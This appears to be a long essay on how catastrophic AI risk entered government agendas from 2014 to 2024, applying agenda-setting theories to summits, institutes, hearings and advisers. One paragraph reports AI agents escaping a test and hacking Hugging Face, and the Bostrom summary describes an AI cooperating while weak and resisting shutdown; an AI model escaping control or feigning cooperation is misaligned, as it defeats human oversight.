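# How catastrophic AI risk reached government agendas, 2014–2024

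## What it means for AI risk to be on a government's agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a lethal, easily transmitted virus, or from loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that people can no longer correct. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or suffers damage from which it never recovers.

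The idea that AI could be catastrophic is much older than any government's interest in it. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than humans could threaten their existence, only a few writers, scientists and entrepreneurs shared the worry. Ten years later, governments had responded with a series of international summits, institutes that test AI models, a US executive order and a tier of European Union law. The core of the argument had hardly changed since 1965, so it can't by itself explain why governments took it up when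 they did.

### A different subject from bias and fraud

Most AI policy has nothing to do with catastrophe. When a lender's algorithm turns down applicants because of their race, or a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the harm is already happening. Officials can count the victims and start from existing law on discrimination and fraud. Catastrophic risk has no victims to count, so the case for taking it seriously rests on arguments, forecasts and laboratory tests, often about systems that nobody has built yet.

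Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, reserved the term "AI risk policy" for measures meant to reduce catastrophic risk to society. They included indirect measures, such as a stronger privacy law that would slow AI development by shrinking the supply of training data. That definition is too broad for judging what governments did, because almost any rule about technology would qualify, whatever its drafters intended. A stricter test is whether officials themselves connected the measure with catastrophic harm.

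The distinction matters because governments were working on AI well before 2023. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Ethics came up often, mainly as privacy, transparency and trust, and officials tended to justify it as a way of getting consumers to adopt AI. The events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry. Counting mentions of AI's risks in those years would show an active agenda, but not whether anyone in government was thinking about extinction.

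### Agendas and degrees of uptake

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the fact that governments face more problems than they have attention for, and asks why some problems reach the agenda and why some of those never become policy. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the two parts of this question separate names in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The governmental agenda is the list of subjects to which people in and around government are paying serious attention at a given time. The decision agenda is "a smaller set of items that is being decided upon", as Kingdon is quoted in *Agenda Setting (Week 7)*, a set of student lecture notes on Knowt.

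What a government then does with a concern, its uptake, comes in four degrees.

- It mentions the concern. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 included a sentence saying that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks but doesn't share their aims.
- It assesses the concern. In October 2016 the Obama White House considered long-term fears about superintelligent AI and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.
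- It gives the concern staff and money, as Britain did with the AI Safety Institute it launched in November 2023.
- It makes binding rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a category that its preamble extends to biological weapons and failures of control.

The scale measures government action, whether or not the government agreed with the concern. In 2016, for example, the White House considered the concern and set it aside. A passing mention doesn't prove that the subject was even on the governmental agenda. Funding and rules do imply a place on the decision agenda, but a subject can be on that agenda without leading to either. California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but the governor vetoed it in September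 2024.

The degrees also face different opponents. Perry and Uuk use the political scientist Theodore Lowi's scheme, which sorts policies by whom they affect. Setting up a new agency rearranges government, and research grants benefit their recipients at the taxpayer's expense. Regulation restricts somebody's behaviour, and Perry and Uuk think the fight over AI safety standards would be mostly among regulators, experts and business, with the public paying little attention. The reasons a government sets up an institute may therefore not explain why it passes a statute.

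### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon developed his theory of multiple streams after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. In this theory, noticing problems, devising options and choosing between them go on side by side, rather than passing in sequence from officials to civil servants to a minister. In the problem stream, people argue that some condition demands action, and point to statistics, a failing programme or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals, often long before anyone in power asks for them, and drop those that look unworkable or offend prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

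A policy window opens, usually briefly, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, reputation or money in an idea and may work inside or outside government.

If AI risk advanced this way, much of the important work happened before 2023. Somebody had already thought of testing models before release, or of setting a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which rules apply), and had enough access to government to get a minister's attention. The proposal also had to look feasible. Schiff suggests that privacy did comparatively well in US strategy documents because people believed it had technical fixes, whereas a remedy for inequality would have conflicted with other goals.

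The multiple streams framework is too flexible. Kingdon developed its concepts from interviews and did not design them to test hypotheses. With three streams and a policy entrepreneur to draw on, an analyst can fit almost any success into the framework afterwards.

### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" to mean a push that gets officials to notice a problem, which could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes limiting the term to disasters. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a specific community of place or interest. The public and policy elites learn of it at the same time. Even an event that meets all these conditions is only a *potential* focusing event,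 because nobody can tell how focal it was until its effects appear. Birkland's earlier work looked for these effects over the two years after an event.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill fits the definition. In March 1989 a tanker ran aground off Alaska and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The accident was sudden, and spills of that size were rare in American waters. The harm to birds, sea mammals and beaches was visible, and it angered local people. Senators and voters saw the pictures on television. Afterwards environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and mentioned spills by name, while oil industry representatives appeared less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, within the two years.

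People can credit a famous event with a change that was already well under way, as happened with Three Mile Island. In 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down, with no visible damage and, by all accounts, no deaths. The nuclear industry came to Congress willingly and presented the accident as a success for its layers of safety systems. Birkland, citing research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, points out that the closed circle of officials and legislators that had promoted nuclear power had broken up by 1974, five years before the accident. Many people still believe that the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States.

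OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. The release was sudden for the public, though specialists had watched its predecessors for years. Officials and voters discovered ChatGPT in the same weeks, often by using it. The case for counting the release as one of Birkland's events fails on harm, because few people suffered anything visible, the early complaints were about school essays and invented facts, and no community could call itself the victim. Birkland also has in mind events that the main players do not control, but OpenAI, one of those players, chose the release date.

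ChatGPT doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it didn't itself show that greater harm could follow. A grounded tanker shows what the next spill would look like, but people had to argue that a chatbot that writes passable essays pointed to a catastrophe. ChatGPT fits better under what Kingdon called a symbol. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Kingdon thought such symbols catch on because they capture something that people already sense more vaguely. They usually reinforce an existing concern rather than start one. If that is what happened with ChatGPT, there should be traces of the concern in and around governments before November 2022.

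A shock gives people a chance to promote solutions they already favoured. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation specialists revived a wide range of old security proposals, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions the political right had wanted for years. ChatGPT likewise gave people worried about copyright, jobs, disinformation or extinction a chance to raise their concerns. It may explain why ministers wanted to act on AI in 2023, but not why some of them chose to address catastrophic risk.

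An event closer to Birkland's type came only in July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked, and OpenAI then revealed that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test. By then, government institutes for AI safety were more than two years old.

### Bursts, fading attention and experts

Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain why American policies that look immovable for decades sometimes collapse within a few years. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, describes research on eight issues across the twentieth century. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter"; twenty years later they thought it dangerous and somehow devious. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability with occasional bursts of change punctuated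 equilibrium.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) traces the mechanism to scarce attention. Small communities of specialists handle thousands of subjects at once, out of public view, while presidents and legislatures can take only a few at a time. A single interest may dominate such a community and hold a policy monopoly, which lasts as long as one favourable image of the subject prevails. If that image becomes unfavourable, or a different body takes up the subject, newcomers arrive who want to rewrite the rules, and each change makes the next one easier. The institutions the newcomers create often stay in place after public attention has moved on.

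Schiff's documents show that AI in the United States was initially portrayed as a source of growth and national advantage. This report looks for a shift to portraying it as a danger instead, or for the subject moving from science and business departments to presidents and prime ministers.

The economist Anthony Downs was less hopeful about what remains once attention fades. His issue-attention cycle (1972), whose main illustration was ecology, has five stages. At first only specialists worry. Then the public discovers the problem with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the subject enters a "post-problem" stage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea and found that reorganisation within government peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This is compatible with Baumgartner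 and Jones if agencies created at the peak survive the decline, so public attention and institutions need to be measured separately in 2025 and 2026.

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal volume on international policy coordination, Haas (1992) gives scientists a larger role after the opening stage than either theory does. He describes epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging knowledge and a policy project. Officials facing a problem they don't understand, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, turn to these experts to learn what is happening and even what their own country's interests are. Officials often ask only after a crisis, though the experts' findings can themselves be the shock that prompts them. If members of the network then gain power inside ministries and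 international secretariats, their influence can become permanent.

AI experts may not have formed such a community. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, warned of human extinction, while Yann LeCun, another founder, denied that a superintelligent machine would have a drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed it in. Haas observes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. He also takes seriously the cynical view that leaders may defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. For example, a prime minister who already wanted to host a summit might favor the scientists whose warnings helped justify it.

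Two more explanations come from public debate about AI. One is that famous people made the concern respectable. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced it by 2015. The other is that AI companies promoted the concern because it served their commercial interests. There is enough evidence for and against this second claim that it needs separate treatment.

These accounts lead to different predictions about how catastrophic AI risk would reach government agendas. The officials and advocates who worked from inside government correspond to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs and to any of Haas's experts who obtained posts.

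| Explanation | Who moves first | What comes before uptake | How long uptake lasts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Entrepreneurs in or near office | A finished proposal, then a favourable turn in politics | Briefly, unless officials decide while the window is open | Uptake with no ready proposal and no traceable entrepreneur |
| Focusing event | Nobody by design; officials react | A sudden, visible harm within about two years | Varies; often fades fast | An institute or a law with no such event before it |
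| Punctuated equilibrium | Newcomers to a specialists' field | AI acquires an image of danger, or a new body takes it up | Attention is short, institutions endure | Slow, even growth, or a burst with image and venue unchanged |
| Issue-attention cycle | Specialists, then an alarmed public | A jump in public concern | Until the costs become plain | Uptake while the public is indifferent |
| Epistemic community | Recognised experts | Official uncertainty and requests for advice | Long, if experts gain posts | Officials who decided first and consulted afterwards |
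| Famous endorsers | Celebrities and entrepreneurs | A prominent warning that officials then cite | As long as the press cares | The same people warning for years without result |
| Company interests | AI companies | Lobbying and private meetings | As long as the measure suits the firms | Rules that the leading firms fought and lost |

### Too many causes at once

The table is hard to use because the supposed causes arrived together in 2023. In the eleven weeks between 14 March and 30 May, OpenAI released GPT-4; Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models; Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger; the White House summoned the heads of the leading companies; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that government license powerful models; and hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence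 warning about extinction. Supporters of almost any row can cite those weeks as evidence. The events also influenced one another, since the letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark and reporters asked politicians about the letter.

Researchers who study agenda-setting have seen this problem in other policy areas. In the United States in the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with the data series, Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to name the primary cause.

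The order of events can at least rule out some possible causes. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, so the extinction statement of 30 May can't have led to that funding, although it could have influenced what the taskforce did later. But governments make decisions before they publish them, sometimes months before, so an event that came before a document may still have come after the decision.

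Drafts, minutes, diaries of ministers' meetings and later testimony can narrow that gap by showing whom officials consulted and whose wording they adopted. These sources warrant some suspicion, because officials prefer to record respectable reasons, such as advice from leading scientists rather than a request from a company.

Comparing governments is probably the best way to find out what put AI risk on their agendas. The same chatbot, letters and celebrities reached London, Washington, Brussels and Beijing within days, but the results differed widely, so these shared influences can't by themselves explain the differences. Haas's contributors used this approach, comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't, and one country's policymakers over time. But governments also have different powers. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, members of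 Congress blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, then legislated on criminal penalties and school security funding, which were within their powers. If one government issues an executive order and another passes a statute, the difference may reflect their constitutions more than their views about AI.

### Timeline

- July 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 12 October 2016: The Obama White House concludes that fears of superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.
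- 22 September 2021: Britain's National AI Strategy mentions the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 24 April 2023: Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
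- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI that includes reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with China and the United States among the signatories of its declaration, and launches its AI Safety Institute.
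- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier AI.

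## Famous warnings and the first official answers, 2014–2016

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that once an AI was as good as human researchers, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described could carry it far beyond human level very quickly. A brilliant machine wouldn't necessarily have decent goals, and might aim only to make more paper clips. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can switch the machine off, so such a machine might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it no longer had to. Bostrom concluded that people would have to learn how to control a superintelligent machine before building one, because they might not get a second try.

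Most of the public heard this from people more famous than Bostrom. In spring 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Bill Gates wrote in January 2015 that he couldn't understand why some people were not concerned.

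These warnings contained few specific requests to government. Musk told the MIT audience that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, but didn't say what a regulator should do.

### The letter of January 2015

AI researchers had mostly stayed out of the argument, and some thought the press was maligning their field. In the first days of 2015, leading researchers met economists, lawyers and specialists in catastrophic risk at a private conference in Puerto Rico. According to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised the conference. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER, paid for it.

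The conference produced a four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories praised the possible benefits of AI, which might include an end to disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to gain them while avoiding "pitfalls". An attached twelve-page paper set out what the research should cover: whether engineers had built a system correctly, whether they had built the right system, whether it was secure, and whether they could still correct it if they had got it wrong. Many of the paper's examples were near-term, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but it ended with the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence. The signatories did not ask for a law, a regulator or a limit on what anyone could build.

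That modesty probably explains the range of people who signed. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, wanted a text that could unite people who feared extinction with people like Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who objected to the one-sided coverage of AI's dangers, and both groups signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed some of the first seventy or so signatories: Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; Peter Norvig of Google; and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed too. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter, nearly 7,000 people had added their names, many of them Fellows of the AAAI.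 But the letter gave ministers nothing to decide, except perhaps whether to spend more on research.

Private donors spent more. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced Musk's gift on 22 January. According to *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (Oxford Martin School, 2015), Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. He had been warning about AI for months before the letter, so the researchers didn't change his mind, but they gave him a respectable reason to donate.

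Almost 300 teams applied for the money. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years for work in computer science, law, economics and policy. The institute had planned to give out roughly $6 million in this round, and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning), added $1,186,000. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) reported that £1 million would go to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre. The sums were large for such a small field, but the whole programme came to about $2.3 million a year, while the US government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

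### Three answers on one day

Governments gave their first considered replies on 12 October 2016. That day the White House and a House of Commons committee each published a report on AI, and *Wired* published an interview with President Obama on the subject.

An interagency subcommittee that the White House had set up in May wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 written responses. The report spent less than a page on superintelligence. It gave a fair description of Good's intelligence explosion and its worst outcome, a world in which humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It added that this had long been a theme of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders, whom it did not name, had recently drawn attention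 to it.

The council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. First, it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. Decades of attempts to get there by extending narrow systems had made little headway, and the field had a record of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Second, the council thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

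The council's case that human-level AI was far off was weaker than the report suggested. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Later in the report, the council cited a survey, co-written by Bostrom, in which half the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Holding both views would mean expecting the odds to rise sharply in the four years between. The council also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss, but this is as much a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts as alarming ones.

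The claim that the policies would be the same anyway had support outside government. Baum (2016) had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* six days earlier that people worried about distant AI and people worried about present-day AI could often back the same measures. This is true of research on making systems reliable and of hiring officials who understand the technology, but not of every measure. A rule requiring companies to tell the government when they train a very large model, like the one in Biden's 2023 executive order, has little to do with privacy or the safety of self-driving cars. Officials adopt such a rule only if they think the largest models could be dangerous in themselves. Nobody was pressing the White House for one in 2016, so the council could say that both concerns led to the same policies without having to reject a proposal that served only one concern.

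The council still recommended that the subcommittee watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior officials, that the government monitor other countries' progress, and that industry keep the government informed. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. Some answered that a single system would handle broader and less structured tasks, such as cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others looked for a single method that could replace many separate ones, or for a system that could apply what it had learned in one task, such as translating Spanish, to another, such as writing poetry in Russian. The council also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories secretive. A companion plan for federal research listed long-term safety among the topics worth studying, including ways to confine a self-modifying system while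 people evaluated it. The White House had thus endorsed what the open letter asked for, but it attached no budget or new staff to that research, and the administration left office three months later.

Obama was more relaxed still, taking misuse seriously but treating loss of control as a problem for later. According to MIT News, he discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for an issue of *Wired* that Obama guest-edited. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) quotes him as instructing his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems. He did not dismiss catastrophe entirely, since in the same conversation he imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get hold of the nuclear codes.

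### The Commons hears from Oxford

The British inquiry began in March 2016, after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first session on 24 May by quoting Musk's warning about the demon. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Members brought up *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Demolition Man*, and at one point Blackwood offered to draw the meeting back from the "apocalyptic abyss".

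The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. He told the MPs that the average expert in surveys gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. Blackwood repeated the 10 per cent figure, cited Hawking, and asked what legislators should be doing now.

Cotton-Barratt, a witness from the best-known institute on existential risk, gave Parliament a cautious answer. He said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and legislators shouldn't try to write them, but they should make sure that the rules they wrote for the next few years would still work if AI improved radically. He also said more people should study how to verify what a learning system would do. Such work would be premature for most technologies, but he thought the stakes justified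 starting early with AI. When the MP Matt Warman asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt thought the council that the government was already planning for data science was probably enough for the time being.

His institute had been bolder in writing. Together with the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and another Oxford group, it suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) recommended something similar, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. It would set out principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The MPs also thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules. They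 quoted Hawking's "worst mistake" in their introduction, but their closing list of ethical issues consisted of verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, and did not mention extinction. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, told UKTN (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. It never set up the commission at the Turing Institute.

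### Musk asks the governors for a regulator

On 15 July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He said governments normally regulate after a run of disasters and years of public anger, as they had with cars and aircraft, but that this would be too late for AI. This time he also proposed an agency that would learn what the companies were doing before writing rules.

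Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulation. He was surprised that Musk, an entrepreneur, wanted rules before anyone knew what they would regulate. Musk replied that this was why the first step should be to find out. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", and newspapers covered the disagreement as a quarrel between billionaires.

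No agency was created. In May 2018 the Trump administration told companies at a White House meeting that it meant to remove barriers to AI. That September, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get AI regulated and that it had been futile. No state passed a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk until California did in 2025.

### Why fame did not bring staff or rules

The years 2014–2016 are a good test of whether famous endorsers put AI risk on government agendas. Hawking, Musk and Gates were about as well known as any group of endorsers could be, and there was no chatbot or disaster that could explain the attention instead. They did get the subject mentioned: a parliamentary chair opened a hearing with Musk's words, MPs printed Hawking's, and the White House felt obliged to answer unnamed "industry leaders". They also got it assessed, although the White House disagreed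 with them. They did not get an official whose job was catastrophic AI risk, or a rule about it. Fame seems to be enough to make a government respond to an idea, though the response may be a polite refusal.

A defender of the endorsement explanation could reasonably say that governments had few proposals to adopt, but this can't be the whole explanation. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained that writers on the subject treated it as a technical challenge rather than a political one. They thought the danger lay in programming the wrong goals, so the remedy was better programming. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, had started on the political side, but they offered considerations for policymakers to weigh rather than draft legislation. There was therefore little in what Kingdon calls the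 policy stream, but governments did have some proposals to work with. The Commons committee had recommended a commission and specified its base and remit, and Musk had suggested a fact-finding agency that was crude but possible to create, yet neither was adopted.

The apparent distance of the technology explains more. The White House council gave it as a reason to leave current policy alone, Obama told his security team not to worry as much yet, and Mathias's committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field. Thinking general AI was far off didn't have to lead to delay. Jennings thought so too, but told the MPs that engagement with the public needed to start at once. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but the MPs concluded that a program that could only play Go was still narrow. Officials may prefer to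 say "not yet" rather than "we don't believe you" because it offends nobody. But they had heard the 10 per cent estimate for the 2020s and did not treat it as urgent, which suggests that they judged urgency by how close the technology looked rather than by surveys. If so, a product that made general AI look close could persuade officials that the risk was urgent, which Hawking's warnings had not done.

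The endorsers may also have had a slower effect, by making it safe for AI researchers to discuss the danger. The committee's report is some evidence of this, since it cited work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" that an AI system would not learn to resist, and a June 2016 paper on safety problems by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In later interviews for the Future of Life Institute, Anca Dragan of Berkeley worried about systems that behave in unwanted ways because people are bad at specifying objectives, which is a sober version of Bostrom's point. The institute had an interest in finding such people, and some of them would have reached the subject without Musk's help. Still, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement on extinction, and the Oxford and Cambridge centres that received Musk's money later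 supplied governments with advisers. This influence spread through researchers and the posts they later held, and took years to reach ministers.

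## People and posts in place before ChatGPT, 2017–2022

Between 2017 and 2022, most voters heard little about catastrophic AI risk, and few official documents mentioned it. A small number of people who worried about it became advisers in London and Washington, and one American foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work in Washington. Their posts and grants are on record, but their influence is harder to establish because advisers rarely sign the passages they suggest and officials rarely explain where their wording came from.

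### How the field found its members

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They open with an imagined American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, debates the future of humanity on web forums and then takes a job building language models. They examine four activities that help people follow this path. Forums and career advisers introduce newcomers to the ideas and jobs. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Researchers post papers on the same forums, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions that members think important. Ahmed and her colleagues argue in the abstract that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

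Money sped this up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to the field through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that November, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, but the community survived.

Members shared a view of which harms mattered most. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues, who describe practitioners as people interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events" that machine learning might cause. The paper itself argues against drawing a sharp line between such events and ordinary harms. Where that line is drawn affects policy, because an adviser who started out in the forums would bring different priorities to a ministry than one who had studied racial bias in sentencing software.

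*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two other findings by Ahmed and colleagues, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it risks becoming a monoculture. If ten advisers all took their estimates from the same few forecasters, a minister who consulted them would not hear ten independent opinions. Ahmed and colleagues explain how members of the community came to agree, but this can't settle whether their shared views are true or how much governments listened.

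They call the network an epistemic community, by which they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Haas also required recognised expertise. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the political scientist Mai'a Cross's more demanding list of conditions to AI researchers in general. According to Cross, experts have most influence when an issue is both uncertain and salient, when they know the decision-makers, and when respected data exist and the experts' goals suit the institutions they are addressing. It also helps to start early, while the work is still technical, and to be more credible and united than rival groups. Before ChatGPT, the safety community was united and early, and it was getting to know officials. But the issue was not salient, and finance ministries were unlikely to spend money on the basis of a survey of guesses about AGI.

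### Oxford and Cambridge advisers in London

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supported a new all-party group for future generations in Parliament, an informal group of interested MPs and peers, and supplied its secretariat. CSER said openly that the purpose was to challenge short-term thinking and encourage discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk". It also met civil servants and sent evidence to select committees.

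In a case study for the REF, the exercise in which Britain's funding bodies grade university research, the centre described the group as one of the most tangible results of its policy work. Universities earn money by demonstrating such influence, so the centre had a reason to describe the group generously. An all-party group cannot compel ministers to act.

A House of Lords inquiry into how Britain plans for extreme risks gave the centre more formal access, though Lords committees can only make recommendations. According to CSER, its founder Martin Rees and its affiliate Des Browne, a former defence secretary, both sat on the committee. Catherine Rhodes, the executive director, gave oral evidence on biosecurity, and her colleague Simon Beard gave evidence on technological risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted on the centre's behalf, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained how to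 define and classify extreme risks, up to human extinction.

Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent the same inquiry something closer to a finished proposal. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)* included costings and a breakdown of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He argued that the government had an excellent opportunity to act, because Covid-19 had exposed Britain's poor planning for extreme risks and because a review of defence and foreign policy and a reform of the civil service were already under way. Kingdon would have recognised this as an attempt to use a policy window. A pandemic had opened the window, and AI came in as another extreme risk, so an analyst looking only for AI disasters would miss this route to the agenda.

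Some researchers moved from universities into full-time advice. Jess Whittlestone worked at two Cambridge centres before joining the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. TIME reported that she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details of AI policy. SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a biography of a Cambridge centre's director, says he advised the government "up to Ministerial level".

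Some officials in Downing Street were also concerned. James Phillips was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had brought into government. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and grew more worried over time. By his account, researchers at the companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened of what they were building. Phillips wrote the article a few days before the Bletchley summit to call for regulation, so with hindsight he may have remembered the concern as stronger than it was. But if his account is roughly right, officials were seeking information directly from company researchers as well as from academics at Oxford and Cambridge.

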